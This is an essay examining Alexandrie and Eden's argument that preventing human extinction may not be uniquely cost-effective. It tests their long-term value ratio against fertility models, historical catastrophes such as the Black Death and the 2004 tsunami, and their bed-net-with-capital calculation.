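# Alexandrie and Eden on whether preventing human extinction is uniquely cost-effective

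## The argument for putting extinction first, and how the paper tests it

The long-run argument holds that preventing human extinction deserves priority over every other cause, because only extinction removes all future generations. It is one of the best-known arguments in longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, and researchers have used it to estimate the value of protection against asteroids, climate change and pandemics. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept the argument's ethics but dispute its defenders' assumption that population would recover from any catastrophe that leaves survivors, since standard models of fertility do not guarantee a recovery.

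The argument goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. If only people now alive count, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times the difference between that war and extinction. Parfit expected most people to consider the first difference greater, and he thought they were badly wrong. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so almost all of human history would still lie ahead of the survivors of the 99% war but would be lost if everyone died.

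If we count lives, this ranking depends on how many descendants the survivors have. If population stayed 99% lower for good, the first step would eliminate 99% of the lives that people would otherwise have lived and the second step the remaining 1%, which would reverse Parfit's ranking. The ranking holds only if the survivors and their descendants make up more than half of that original number of lives. Parfit doesn't argue in this passage that they would.

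Parfit said that two different groups could share the conclusion. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of total happiness, while others, who care little about such totals, would regret the lost achievements in science, art and moral progress, the best of which probably lie in future centuries. Alexandrie and Eden test the version of the argument that counts lives. Their criticism applies less to the version based on achievements, since a permanently smaller humanity might still achieve the same things, only later.

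Parfit was right that most people don't see the step from near-extinction to extinction as the bigger one. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave a British sample a version of his comparison in which the smaller catastrophe kills 80% of people instead of 99%. Of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 23% judged the step to extinction to be the bigger one. The figure was 50% in a separate group that first read a short text about long-term consequences. But that group read that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, which is the assumption Alexandrie and Eden question.

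Later longtermists gave the argument its strongest form by estimating the number of future lives. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) list scenarios that range from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds settle the Milky Way. The largest scenarios dominate the expected number of lives. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected number, while a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds at least 10³² to it.

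The size of the future matters to a donor only if they can affect it, and extinction is unusual because it is permanent. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows about a green. Most gusts have no lasting effect, but a ball that drops into a hole stays there. Extinction is such a hole, a "persistent state". They use an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system would cut the chance of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. With a cautious 100 trillion expected future people, that saves 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each.

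The cost per life saved by asteroid defence takes every descendant into account, unlike Greaves and MacAskill's figure of about $4,000 for antimalarial bed nets. Asteroid defence looks like a bargain in this comparison. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they leave out the long-run effects of bed nets, and say only that they doubt bed nets are the best way to improve the far future. The omission matters a great deal if a change in population short of extinction is also a persistent state.

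### The premises

The Global Priorities Institute in Oxford issued Alexandrie and Eden's paper as a working paper in July 2023, when Alexandrie was at the institute and Eden was in the economics department at Brandeis University. In August 2025 it became chapter 20 of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, with "Existential" in the title changed to "Extinction". The new word is better because the argument in dispute concerns extinction alone, whereas *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) defines an existential risk as anything that threatens humanity's entire future.

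Alexandrie and Eden reduce the long-run argument to two premises:

- **P1.** The value of an intervention is roughly proportional to the increase it brings in expected long-run population.
- **P2.** An extra philanthropic dollar raises expected long-run population most when it goes to preventing extinction.

It follows that the extra dollar does most good there.

P1 rests on two claims. *Generalized totalism* is the view that social value rises linearly with the number of good lives, whenever people live them. *Astronomical stakes* is the view that the expected number of people in the far future is vastly larger than the number alive now or soon to be born, and that we should expect their lives to be good. Together they imply that the present generation accounts for a negligible share of expected value, so nearly all the value of an intervention comes from its effect on how many people live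 in the future.

Many people reject P1. Greaves and colleagues mention that one can do so by holding that we should make lives good but that creating good lives has no moral weight, that bad lives weigh more than good ones, or that future lives will be bad on the whole. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge important counterarguments but grant P1 for the rest of the paper. This makes their challenge harder for longtermists to dismiss, because even someone who shares all of a longtermist's values has to answer it.

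Alexandrie and Eden target P2, which also rests on two assumptions. *Recovery* is the assumption that any change in population short of extinction is temporary. *Priority of saving lives* is the assumption that the cheapest way to raise long-run population is to save lives. Under Recovery, a vaccine or a bed net changes the population only for a while, so preventing extinction is the only kind of lifesaving that can shape the far future. Priority of saving lives then excludes methods that save nobody, such as changing norms about family size or permanently enlarging the supply of natural resources.

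P2 requires both assumptions. Alexandrie and Eden check them against three models of fertility, in which social norms, natural resources or parents' economic choices determine the number of births. They find that none of the models satisfies both assumptions.

Alexandrie and Eden examine only what they call population-affecting interventions, which work mainly by changing how many people live. They set aside changes in how well people live at a given time, which is a large exclusion. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that many interventions can substantially influence the long-term future without reducing existential risk. So even if P2 were completely vindicated, extinction prevention would still have rivals outside the class that Alexandrie and Eden examine.

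### The long-term value ratio

A donor could compare a risk of extinction with a risk of something smaller by estimating how much a dollar would lower each probability. Nobody knows those figures with any confidence, so Alexandrie and Eden infer them from what governments already spend.

Suppose the world's policymakers have a fixed budget for averting several possible disasters and care only about people now alive. Let U be the fraction of these people left alive, relative to a world without a disaster. With no disaster, U₀ = 1. If a disaster kills a quarter of the population, U is 0.75, and if it causes extinction, U is 0. If policymakers spend mᵢ on averting disaster i, its probability is Cᵢ(mᵢ). Spending more lowers the probability, but each additional dollar lowers it by less, because policymakers fund the most effective measures first.

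Policymakers divide the budget so as to make the expected value of U as high as possible. When they have found the best division, moving a dollar from one risk to another gains them nothing. For every risk i, then,

C′ᵢ(mᵢ)(Uᵢ − U₀) = λ

The first term is the change in the disaster's probability from one more dollar, which is negative. The bracket is the change in current lives if the disaster happens, which is also negative. Their product is the benefit of the last dollar, measured in current lives, and it equals λ for every risk.

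Now a small donor arrives who values all lives, current and future. Let W stand for the total of those lives on the same scale, so that W₀ = 1 and extinction again gives 0. A dollar from the donor changes the probability of disaster i by the same C′ᵢ(mᵢ), and the donor's gain is C′ᵢ(mᵢ)(Wᵢ − W₀). The first equation says that C′ᵢ(mᵢ) equals λ/(Uᵢ − U₀). Substituting, the donor's gain is

λ(Wᵢ − W₀)/(Uᵢ − U₀)

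Since λ is the same for every risk, only the fraction can make reducing one risk more cost-effective than reducing another. Alexandrie and Eden call this fraction the long-term value ratio. It is the percentage of all current and future lives that would be lost in an event, divided by the percentage of current lives that would be lost.

An invented example shows why the unknown probabilities cancel out. Suppose the world has 8 billion people and the last million dollars spent on any risk saves 1,000 current lives in expectation. Spent on extinction, that money cuts the probability by 1.25 in ten million. Spent on a catastrophe that would kill 25% of people, it must cut the probability by 5 in ten million, four times as much, because only a quarter as many lives are at stake. If that catastrophe would eliminate 5% of all current and future lives, spending the money on it saves 0.25 ten-millionths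 of those lives in expectation, while spending it on extinction saves 1.25 ten-millionths, five times as much. Dividing the share of all lives lost by the share of current lives lost gives the same result, since 5% divided by 25% is 0.2, and the ratio for extinction is 1.

Extinction always scores 1, because it takes 100% of current lives and 100% of all lives. This score is a fixed benchmark for everything else. It does not imply that preventing extinction is cheap or that the future is large.

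If the population fully recovers, every smaller catastrophe falls below that mark. Suppose the population would have stayed constant without the 25% catastrophe, and that it climbs back steadily over 400 years. The average shortfall in that period is 12.5%, which is equivalent to losing the full population for 50 years. If humanity would have lasted 1,000 years, the loss is about 5% of all lives and the ratio is 0.2. If humanity would have lasted a million years, the ratio is 0.0002. As Alexandrie and Eden note, the ratio for a smaller catastrophe with full recovery tends towards zero as the future gets longer, so preventing extinction looks better and better by comparison.

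Without recovery, the length of the future doesn't affect the comparison. A catastrophe that leaves population 25% lower for as long as humanity lasts removes 25% of all future lives, whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion, and it scores 1. So Astronomical stakes, which longtermists usually cite in favour of extinction prevention, gives preventing extinction no advantage over averting a permanent proportional loss.

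Full recovery is more than the argument needs in a contest between catastrophes. Alexandrie, in a forum summary of the chapter, says that partial recovery is enough. If an event that kills 10% of people now costs less than 10% of all lives, its ratio is below 1 and extinction prevention wins. If the initial loss grows over time and the event costs more than 10% of all lives, its ratio is above 1 and extinction prevention loses. (The summary accidentally swaps "higher than 1" and "less than 1" in this example; the paper has them the right way round.)

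### What the ratio takes for granted

The derivation holds only under certain conditions. The first is what economists call an interior solution, meaning that policymakers spend something on every risk. If they spend nothing on one, we can infer only that the first dollar spent there would save no more current lives than a dollar spent elsewhere. The ratio is then an upper bound on the donor's gain, and the true gain could be far lower. Alexandrie and Eden point out that this condition is hard to meet for projects with no short-run benefit, which short-sighted policymakers have no reason to fund. Real governments may also fall well short of equalising returns across the risks they do fund.

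The donor must also be small, because a large gift would use up the best remaining opportunities and its average return would be lower than that on its first dollar. If governments expect a foundation to pay for asteroid detection, they may cut their own spending on it, and the gift would end up spread across other risks. Alexandrie and Eden leave this complication out of the model, but suggest that it may matter less if we think of the donor as paying for advocacy that persuades governments to move money.

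The least realistic condition is that each risk has its own budget, which affects no other risk. In pandemic preparedness, a dollar spent on detecting outbreaks or stockpiling protective equipment lowers the odds of a mild pandemic, a terrible one and one that kills everybody. Nobody can buy protection against only "a catastrophe that kills 35%". When risks share a budget, the first equation no longer applies to each event, and the ratio for a single severity is no longer a guide to what a donor can buy.

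A version of the method still works if one applies it to whole programmes. Suppose policymakers equalise returns across programmes, and let *a* be the share of a programme's benefit to current people that comes from making extinction less likely. The rest comes from guarding against smaller catastrophes, which for simplicity all have the same ratio *r*. The programme's score is the weighted average *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*. The table compares two imaginary programmes, one aimed at extinction (*a* = 0.5) and one for general preparedness (*a* = 0.1).

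| Ratio for smaller catastrophes | Programme aimed at extinction | General preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (population mostly recovers) | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 1 (the loss is permanent) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 (the loss grows) | 1.25 | 1.45 |

With separate budgets, the scores would have been 1 and 0.2 in the top row and 1 and 1.5 in the bottom row. Bundling brings the programmes' scores closer together in both rows, which makes it harder to show that extinction prevention is the most cost-effective option and just as hard to show that something else is better.

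Most pandemics are mild, and population probably does recover from mild ones. This lowers the scores of both general preparedness and the programme aimed at extinction below 1, because both programmes prevent mild pandemics, so it does not by itself return extinction prevention to first place. Extinction prevention still leads in the top row because that row assumes that population mostly recovers. Without that assumption, the lead disappears or reverses. If the ratio also varies with severity, the order of two programmes depends on which severities each of them prevents. To rank them, we would need to estimate, for each hazard, how much each programme reduces the chance of a mild disaster, a severe one and extinction.

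## Does population recover when people die but capital survives?

Suppose half of the world's people suddenly died but every farm, factory and road survived. Alexandrie and Eden call this a pure population shock, and a severe pandemic would come close to one. Each surviving farmer would have twice as much land and each factory worker twice as many machines. Wages would rise as employers competed for scarcer workers, and the survivors would own twice as much capital per head. Whether population recovers depends on how many children these richer survivors and their descendants have.

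### Family norms and natural limits

Economists disagree about how much wages and wealth affect family size. In the social determinants model they have no effect, because couples aim for the number of children that people around them consider normal. The survivors are richer, but they and their descendants have as many children as they would have had anyway. If a catastrophe kills half of all people, world population may still grow or shrink afterward, but it stays 50% below the level it would otherwise have reached. The long-term value ratio is therefore 1, whether a catastrophe kills 5% of people or 95%. This result holds only while the norms stay the same, and the model leaves out the possibility that a catastrophe changes them.

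In the Malthusian model, people have more children when they can afford them, and a fixed supply of natural resources limits how much they can produce. In a stable population, couples have just enough children to replace themselves. If half the people die, the survivors have twice as much land each, so their incomes rise and they have more children. As the population grows, each person has less land and incomes fall, until births return to replacement level at the original population size. If each generation were 20% larger than the one before, recovery would take four generations, or about a century. With a long future ahead, the ratio is then close to zero.

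Malthus thought that population would grow until people lived at subsistence. Alexandrie and Eden use "Malthusian" more broadly, for any model in which natural resources cap population, and people at the cap may live well if they prefer small families. Of the three models, only the Malthusian one always produces Recovery. But economists widely consider it irrelevant to modern fertility, because industry now produces much more from the same natural resources and because births have fallen as incomes have grown. Some people expect natural resources to limit population again in the far future.

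### Parents who weigh children against consumption

The Barro-Becker model is the standard tool for studying how economic conditions affect modern fertility. Barro and Becker (1989), in *Fertility Choice in a Model of Economic Growth*, used it to examine child-rearing costs, taxes, and shocks to the initial population and capital. Each generation lives for one period, and a member of generation t has utility

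uₜ = cₜ^σ + α nₜ^(1−ε) uₜ₊₁

Here c is the person's own consumption, n is the number of children and uₜ₊₁ is the utility of each child. The parameter α measures how much parents care about having children. Both exponents lie between 0 and 1, so an extra unit of consumption or an extra child adds less utility than the one before. Since each child's utility includes its own children's utility, parents indirectly care about all their descendants.

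Parents can't spend more than they have:

wₜ + (1 + rₜ)kₜ = cₜ + nₜ(a + b wₜ) + nₜkₜ₊₁

On the left are the parent's wage w and inherited capital k, with the return r that it earns. On the right are the parent's consumption, the cost of raising n children and the capital that each child inherits. Raising a child takes a in goods and a fraction b of the parent's working time, which costs bw in lost wages. (In the general version the goods cost grows with technology, but Alexandrie and Eden assume in their calibration that technology stands still.)

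Total output is

Yₜ = A(Nₜkₜ)^ζ (Nₜ(1 − b nₜ))^(1−ζ)

N is the number of people, so Nk is the total stock of capital and N(1 − bn) is the working time left after childcare. A is productivity, and ζ governs how much capital contributes to output. The two exponents add up to 1, so the model has constant returns to scale. Doubling both people and capital doubles output and leaves wages and incomes per head unchanged. People can build more of every kind of capital, so no fixed stock of land limits the population.

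If N halves and total capital stays the same, capital per worker doubles. With the value of ζ that Alexandrie and Eden use, one third, this raises wages by about 26% if people work the same hours. The wages lost to raising a child also rise by 26%, but the goods cost doesn't change, so the full cost of a child rises by less than the wage. Parents can therefore afford more children. This is the income effect, which also restores population in the Malthusian model. But a child now costs more relative to the goods parents buy for themselves, whose prices haven't changed, so parents may work more and have fewer children. This is the substitution effect. If it is stronger than the income effect, population keeps falling after the catastrophe is over.

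Nothing in the model pulls population back to its old level. The survivors start with unusually large amounts of capital per head. As it wears out, capital per head, wages and births return to normal, and population then stays wherever it happens to be. One billion people with the normal amount of capital each are just as stable as eight billion. The final population therefore depends on the whole path:

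final population = survivors × n₀ × n₁ × n₂ × …

Each n is the number of children per person in one generation, where 1 is replacement. If births are 10% below replacement for two generations and then return to it, the population settles at 81% of the number of survivors.

### How the loss can grow

Alexandrie and Eden put numbers into the model to find out which effect is stronger. A generation lasts 25 years, in which 72% of capital wears out, or about 5% a year. They assume no technological progress, on the view that new ideas will become ever harder to find. The exponents for consumption and children (σ = 0.3 and ε = 0.288) and the costs of a child (a = 11.4 and b = 0.16, or 16% of a parent's working time) come from J. C. Cordoba (2015). They set α to 0.09 so that population would stay constant without a catastrophe.

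When fewer than about 13% of people die, the income effect is stronger and later generations make up part of the loss, so the ratio is below 1. When more die, the substitution effect is stronger and the loss grows, so the ratio is above 1. Alexandrie and Eden don't explain why the substitution effect should become stronger than the income effect as the shock gets larger.

The ratio peaks at just under 2.4, for a shock that kills about 35% of people and leads to a long-run loss of about 84%. On today's numbers, 2.8 billion of 8 billion people would die, and the population would eventually fall from 5.2 billion survivors to about 1.3 billion, a quarter as many. Four generations with births 30% below replacement would produce that fall. That is about one and a half children per woman, which is common in rich countries today, so a decline on this scale is less implausible than it sounds. But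 the paper gives only the final population for each size of shock, not the birth rates along the way, so it is hard to judge whether the path is realistic.

No event can prevent more than 100% of future lives, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of people killed. It is between 1 and 2 for the 50% shock and at most 1.01 for Parfit's 99% war. So even in this calibration, preventing a near-extinction is hardly more cost-effective than preventing extinction. Only preventing a mid-sized catastrophe could be much more cost-effective.

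Alexandrie and Eden conclude only that some catastrophes could have a ratio above 1. They warn against stronger conclusions because both the model and its parameters are uncertain. Their caution seems right to me, because they report results for only one set of parameters, and that set has an odd implication.

When population and consumption are constant, parents are content with what they leave their children only if α(1 + r) = 1. If α is 0.09, capital must therefore earn about 10% a year, but Alexandrie and Eden treat 5% as reasonable elsewhere in the paper.

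The model itself is also open to doubt. The economists Jones and Schoonbroodt wrote that its original formulation "has not been very successful in generating the desired effects". In their estimates, faster productivity growth accounts for about 90% of the predicted fall in fertility before 1880, and changes in mortality account for about 90% of the predicted change from 1880 to 1950. Alexandrie and Eden's calibration holds both constant. It also treats everyone alive as one generation of potential parents, so in the model a plague that killed mainly old people would reduce births as much as one that killed mainly the young.

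### Births after real catastrophes

The Black Death is probably the closest thing in history to a large pure population shock. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, estimate that it killed about 40% of Europe's population and note that it left buildings, land and livestock untouched. Wages rose, though not everywhere at once. In England, real wages fell by about 20% in the first two years, as crops went unharvested and building stopped, and then rose until the mid-fifteenth century.

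Elsewhere the survivors did worse. Egyptian farming relied on irrigation, and after the plague too few people were left to maintain it. Flooding followed, harvests shrank and real wages in Cairo fell. In Spain, income per head declined, which some economic historians attribute to smaller markets with less trade and specialisation. If they are right, returns to scale are not constant, and a smaller population produces less per person. This could matter even more in a modern economy, where most people do specialised work. The survivors of a global catastrophe might then be no richer, and the income and substitution effects would both be weaker or reversed.

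Europe's population took far longer to respond than its wages. In many places it kept falling until about 1450, a century after the plague arrived. England had about 5 million people in 1300 and 3 million in 1500. This doesn't look like a quick Malthusian recovery, but the plague kept coming back, so the long decline may reflect further deaths more than a shortage of births. Cities had regained their old populations by 1500 on average, but mainly because people moved in from the countryside, and more than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500. The world as a whole couldn't recover from a global catastrophe through migration, because there would be no outside population to draw on.

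The Black Death may also have set off something like the substitution effect. Jedwab and colleagues describe a theory by the economists Voigtländer and Voth, in which landowners short of labour switched from crops to livestock. This raised the demand for women's work, so women in northwestern Europe married later and had fewer children, roughly one fewer for every two years of delay. The theory is controversial, and there is evidence that poorer people in England had similar marriage customs a century before the plague.

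Europe's population did eventually recover, and a delay of two or three centuries hardly matters to the long-run argument. But medieval Europe was a farming society with limited land, the kind of society the Malthusian model describes. Its recovery is weak evidence about whether population would recover where family size doesn't depend on how much land people have.

Modern disasters are more relevant in that respect. Nobles, Frankenberg and Thomas (2014), in *The Effects of Mortality on Fertility*, followed women in coastal Indonesia from before the 2004 tsunami until five years after. In the communities where the tsunami killed people, 29% of residents died. The total fertility rate there (the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates) rose from 2.18 to 2.67. In nearby communities without such deaths, it fell from 2.74 to 2.52. The difference between the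 two changes is 0.71 children per woman.

Mothers who had lost a child account for only about 13% of the increase. Women who had no children before the tsunami also started families sooner where more of their neighbours had died, which Nobles and colleagues interpret as a way of rebuilding the population. None of the three models includes this motive. Higher incomes probably don't explain the increase, because the tsunami also destroyed homes and livelihoods, and 73% of leaders in the affected communities said life had got worse in the following year.

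The increase in the birth rate was large, but it replaced few of the dead. Spread over about 35 childbearing years, 0.71 extra children per woman comes to about 0.08 in the four years the researchers measured. If women of childbearing age made up a quarter of the survivors, there were between one and two extra births for every 29 deaths, which replaced about 5% of the loss. If births then returned to normal permanently, the ratio would be about 0.95, and extinction prevention would still come out slightly ahead.

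Cambodia's rebound lasted longer. About a quarter of the population died under the Khmer Rouge in the late 1970s. Heuveline and Poch, in *The impact of violence on fertility*, found that fertility fell by a third under the regime and that a baby boom followed. They attribute the boom to two years of unusually many marriages and a decade in which married couples had more children than before the regime. Some of these births had presumably been postponed, so they made up for the earlier fall in fertility rather than for the deaths.

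Rebounds like these may not be typical. Lee, Batyra and colleagues (2023), in *Human fertility after a disaster*, reviewed 50 studies of natural and technological disasters and found that births fell overall. Of the 24 studies of disease outbreaks, 23 found a fall and one found different results in different countries. These 24 studies are a limited test of the models, even though outbreaks leave capital intact, because none followed births for more than about two years. Eight of them also concern Zika, which kills few people but can cause birth defects, so couples had a special reason to delay having children. Fussell, Burrows and Sastry (2025), in *Learning From Natural Experiments to Accelerate Demographic Research on Climate-Related Threats*, say the evidence on disasters and fertility is too sparse for general conclusions, although births tend to fall during wars and rise afterwards.

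The modern studies cover a decade or so at most, while the ratio depends on where population settles after many generations. The places they study could also trade with and get help from a mostly unharmed world, so wages in Aceh after the tsunami are weak evidence about wages in a world that has lost a third of its workers. The Indonesian and Cambodian cases do show that births can rise after mass death even when people have become poorer, so family norms may respond to a catastrophe in a way the social determinants model rules out. The nearest historical parallel to the long decline in the Barro-Becker calibration is the century of shrinking population after 1348, but repeated plague may be enough to explain that.

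## Catastrophes that destroy people and capital together, and the bed-net calculation

An all-factor shock destroys people and the other inputs to production in equal proportion. A nuclear war or a large asteroid would destroy factories along with the workers, whereas a pandemic leaves the factories standing. Alexandrie and Eden consider their result for all-factor shocks more robust than their result for pure population shocks, because it doesn't depend on the numbers they put into the Barro-Becker model.

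Their example is a nuclear war that kills half the world's people and destroys half its capital. Under constant returns to scale, half the workers with half the capital produce half the output, so wages and the return on capital stay the same. The survivors are as rich as they would have been without the war, so they have just as many children. Population then stays 50% below the level it would otherwise have reached, and the long-term value ratio is 1, the same as for extinction. The size of the war doesn't change the ratio, because parents in these models decide how many children to have based on their own wages and wealth, not on the size of the population.

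Few real catastrophes would destroy people and capital in equal proportion. If a war killed half the people and destroyed three quarters of the capital, each survivor would have half as much capital as before. Wages would fall, and the income and substitution effects would again oppose each other, so the ratio could be above or below 1.

### Land and ideas

A war also leaves most land intact. In the Malthusian model, the survivors of the 50% war would have twice as much land each, and population would recover. Alexandrie concedes in his summary that in all three models population stays down only "if natural resources are destroyed in the same proportion". Nuclear war probably wouldn't destroy that much. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite research which found that smoke from burning cities could kill most crops, but the smoke would clear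 within years. Climate change might do more lasting damage to land.

The extra land per person would not make the survivors much richer today. Eden and Kuruc (2023), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, found that natural resources earn less than 5% of global income. At a 5% share, halving people and capital while leaving resources intact raises income per head by only about 3.5%. But in a Malthusian world, even a small gain would eventually bring population back to its old level. The recovery might take thousands of years, which hardly matters if humanity lasts for millions of years.

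Ideas complicate the result in a different way. A larger population has more inventors, and everyone can use what they invent. Alexandrie and Eden say in a footnote that they ignore this effect, which the economist Charles Jones has emphasised. Eden and Kuruc set it against the scarcity of resources and derive the percentage by which long-run income per head rises when population is 1% larger:

(λ/β − φ_E)/(1 − φ_K)

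Here λ/β is the percentage by which a 1% larger population raises productivity through new ideas. It is between 0.2 and 0.5 in the estimates they use. Natural resources' share of income, φ_E, is between 0.02 and 0.08, and capital's share, φ_K, is between 0.3 and 0.4. The result is between 0.17 and 0.8, so ideas matter more than resources. The formula is for small changes, but if it also held for large ones, halving the population would eventually reduce income per head by 11% to 43%.

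The effect of this on population is unclear. In a Malthusian world, poorer people have fewer children, so the loss would grow. But births have fallen as countries have become richer, and if poorer survivors had larger families, population would partly recover. Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, questions whether people would be poorer at all. With fewer people, new ideas and new lives both arrive more slowly, and each life may have the same living standard as before, only at a later date.

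A ratio of exactly 1 is therefore a middle case. Surviving land lowers the ratio if the Malthusian model is right, and a shortage of ideas could raise or lower it.

### The bed-net calculation

Alexandrie and Eden anticipate the objection that, even if the theory is right, perhaps nobody can buy protection against a catastrophe that destroys people and capital in exact proportion. They propose that a donor could, at least in principle, save a life with antimalarial bed nets and also add one person's share of capital to the world economy. Population and capital would then grow in proportion, which is the reverse of an all-factor shock.

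Alexandrie and Eden use the charity evaluator GiveWell's figure of $5,000 for saving a life with bed nets. To estimate the cost of capital per person, they start from global output of about $12,000 per person per year. About a third of this, $4,000, is income from capital. If capital has to earn 10% a year, half as interest and half to replace what wears out, the average person's share of capital is $4,000/0.1 = $40,000. Saving a life and providing that share of capital therefore costs $45,000, of which nearly 90% is for capital.

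The calculation includes capital because an extra person without it would slightly lower capital per head, which could change how many children people have. In many growth models, people would invest more until capital per head returned to its old level, but those models take population as given. The adjustment works differently in the Barro-Becker model, so Alexandrie and Eden have the donor pay for the capital. The income from it must go to the people whose lives the nets save, since their wealth affects how many children they have. The money must also come out of consumption, because otherwise the donor would only be redirecting existing investment.

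The rest is arithmetic:

- $100 buys 100/45,000 ≈ 0.0022 of a life with its capital.
- Divided by 8 billion people, that is a permanent increase in population of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³.
- If we expect 10²⁴ future lives, the increase adds about 2.75 × 10¹¹ of them.

Greaves and MacAskill, who supply the figure of 10²⁴, estimate that $100 adds 2 × 10⁸ lives if spent on biosecurity and 300,000 if spent on detecting asteroids. The bed-net package therefore looks more than 1,000 times as good as biosecurity.

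Alexandrie and Eden call this astonishing and warn readers not to take it literally. They assume that the Barro-Becker model holds indefinitely, which they find questionable because cloning or mind uploading could change how people reproduce. They also assume that capital can replace natural resources, and admit that the package is unconventional and perhaps politically impractical. They aim only to show that something other than extinction prevention might have a large effect on long-run population.

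The result depends heavily on the choice of model. If social norms alone determine family size, the capital is unnecessary, and bed nets achieve the same result for $5,000, a ninth of the cost of the package. If the Malthusian model holds, the package has no lasting effect on population.

### Comparing the two percentages

The 10²⁴ future lives appear on both sides of the comparison, so they cancel, and the donor only has to compare percentages. A permanent 1% increase in population adds 1% of all future lives, and a cut of one percentage point in the probability of extinction saves about 1% of them in expectation. A billion dollars buys about 22,000 packages, which raise world population by 2.8 in a million. Extinction prevention is more cost-effective if the same billion cuts the probability of extinction by more than 2.8 in a million.

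Greaves and MacAskill's figures fall far short of this. They put the risk that a pandemic causes extinction in the next 100 years at 1 in 22,000, and they assume that $250 billion spent on health systems would reduce that risk by 1%. Each billion dollars would then lower the risk of extinction by 1.8 in a billion. But the published estimates behind their figure range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, and Greaves and MacAskill left out the method that gave the highest estimate because of its flaws. Shulman and Thornley quote an even higher estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, at about 3% over the next century. The table keeps the cost and the 1% reduction fixed and changes only the risk.

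| Pandemic risk over a century | Cut in extinction probability per $1 billion | Advantage of the bed-net package |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 600,000 | 0.07 in a billion | 42,000 times |
| 1 in 22,000 | 1.8 in a billion | 1,500 times |
| 1 in 50 | 800 in a billion | 3.5 times |
| 3 in 100 | 1,200 in a billion | 2.3 times |

In the bottom row, biosecurity would be equally cost-effective if $250 billion reduced the risk by 2.3% instead of 1%. That seems quite possible, because Greaves and MacAskill describe their cost figure as at the extreme upper end of expectations, and the spending would strengthen health systems generally rather than target the worst pandemics. In the second row, biosecurity would be less cost-effective at that price even if it eliminated the risk. If bed nets cost the same at any scale, spending $250 billion on the package would raise population by about 0.07%, roughly 15 times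 the entire risk of extinction from pandemics. So the thousandfold gap mostly reflects a low estimate of pandemic risk, and people who think engineered pandemics are a serious threat have little reason to accept it.

### A conflict with the paper's own framework

The calculation also fits badly with the rest of the paper. Extinction prevention has a ratio of 1, and so does the package, which raises current and future population by the same percentage. If governments have already equalised the returns on their spending, as Alexandrie and Eden assume when they derive the ratio, the two options should be equally cost-effective, but in the calculation one is over 1,000 times more cost-effective than the other.

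The whole gap comes from the number of current lives each dollar saves. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $250 billion on biosecurity cuts the probability of extinction by 1 in 2.2 million. With 8 billion people alive, this saves about 3,600 current lives in expectation, at $69 million each, compared with $45,000 each for the package. Part of the gap is artificial because Greaves and MacAskill count only the effect on extinction, while better health systems would also save many people from smaller outbreaks and ordinary diseases. But governments that cared equally about everyone alive would still not leave bed nets unfunded when they save a life for $5,000. The US Department of Transportation values saving one American life at $11.8 million.

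Shulman and Thornley find a similar failure in spending to prevent catastrophes. They consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States under $400 billion. They expect it to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they think 0.5 is a better estimate. Even with a reduction of only 0.1 points and heavy discounting, they value the benefit to Americans at $646 billion. They conclude that the US is "seriously underspending on preventing catastrophes", and their case doesn't depend on the value of future generations.

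Their figures also make catastrophe prevention look much better compared with the package. Counting people in every country, the programme would save an expected 5 million lives at the lower estimate ($80,000 per life) and 25 million at the higher one ($16,000 per life). If the programme prevents a war, the people it saves also keep their capital, so nobody has to buy capital for them. At the higher estimate, the programme's cost per life is about a third of the package's. If losses of population are permanent, as Alexandrie and Eden's argument requires, the programme would then do more per dollar for long-run population than bed nets with capital, even if none of the catastrophes it prevented would have caused extinction.

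If returns are unequal, a ratio of 1 is not enough to show that an intervention matches extinction prevention. A donor also has to know how much it costs to save a current life by each method. The bed-net calculation tries to compare these costs directly, so it doesn't need to assume equal returns, but its result is only as reliable as the two cost estimates.

### Would the extra people remain extra?

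Saving a child doesn't necessarily make the population larger, because the parents may have fewer children afterwards. Roodman reviewed this question for GiveWell in *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility* (2014). Where women have about two children or fewer, or fertility is falling towards that level, he expects parents to avoid roughly one birth for each child saved, so the population hardly changes. In countries such as Niger and Mali, where couples seem to limit births much less, he thinks a third to a half of a birth avoided per child saved is more plausible. Part of that effect is biological, because a mother whose baby survives keeps breastfeeding, which delays her next pregnancy.

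The studies he trusts most fit this pattern, though he considers all of them open to challenge. In 20 mostly rich countries over the twentieth century, births fell by about 0.8 for each death avoided. In Uttar Pradesh in India, where families were still large, mothers had 0.37 to 0.52 extra births for each baby who died in its first month. A short, unfinished paper on 43,000 women in northern Ghana reported no effect.

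Preventing malaria can also raise births, because women without it carry more pregnancies to term. Births rose in Sri Lanka after the country nearly eradicated malaria in the late 1940s. In *The Effect of Antimalarial Campaigns on Child Mortality and Fertility*, Wilde, Apouey and colleagues (2020) found that bed nets in sub-Saharan Africa reduced child deaths and at first raised births, even though people wanted fewer children and used more contraception. After one to three years, the effect on births turned negative.

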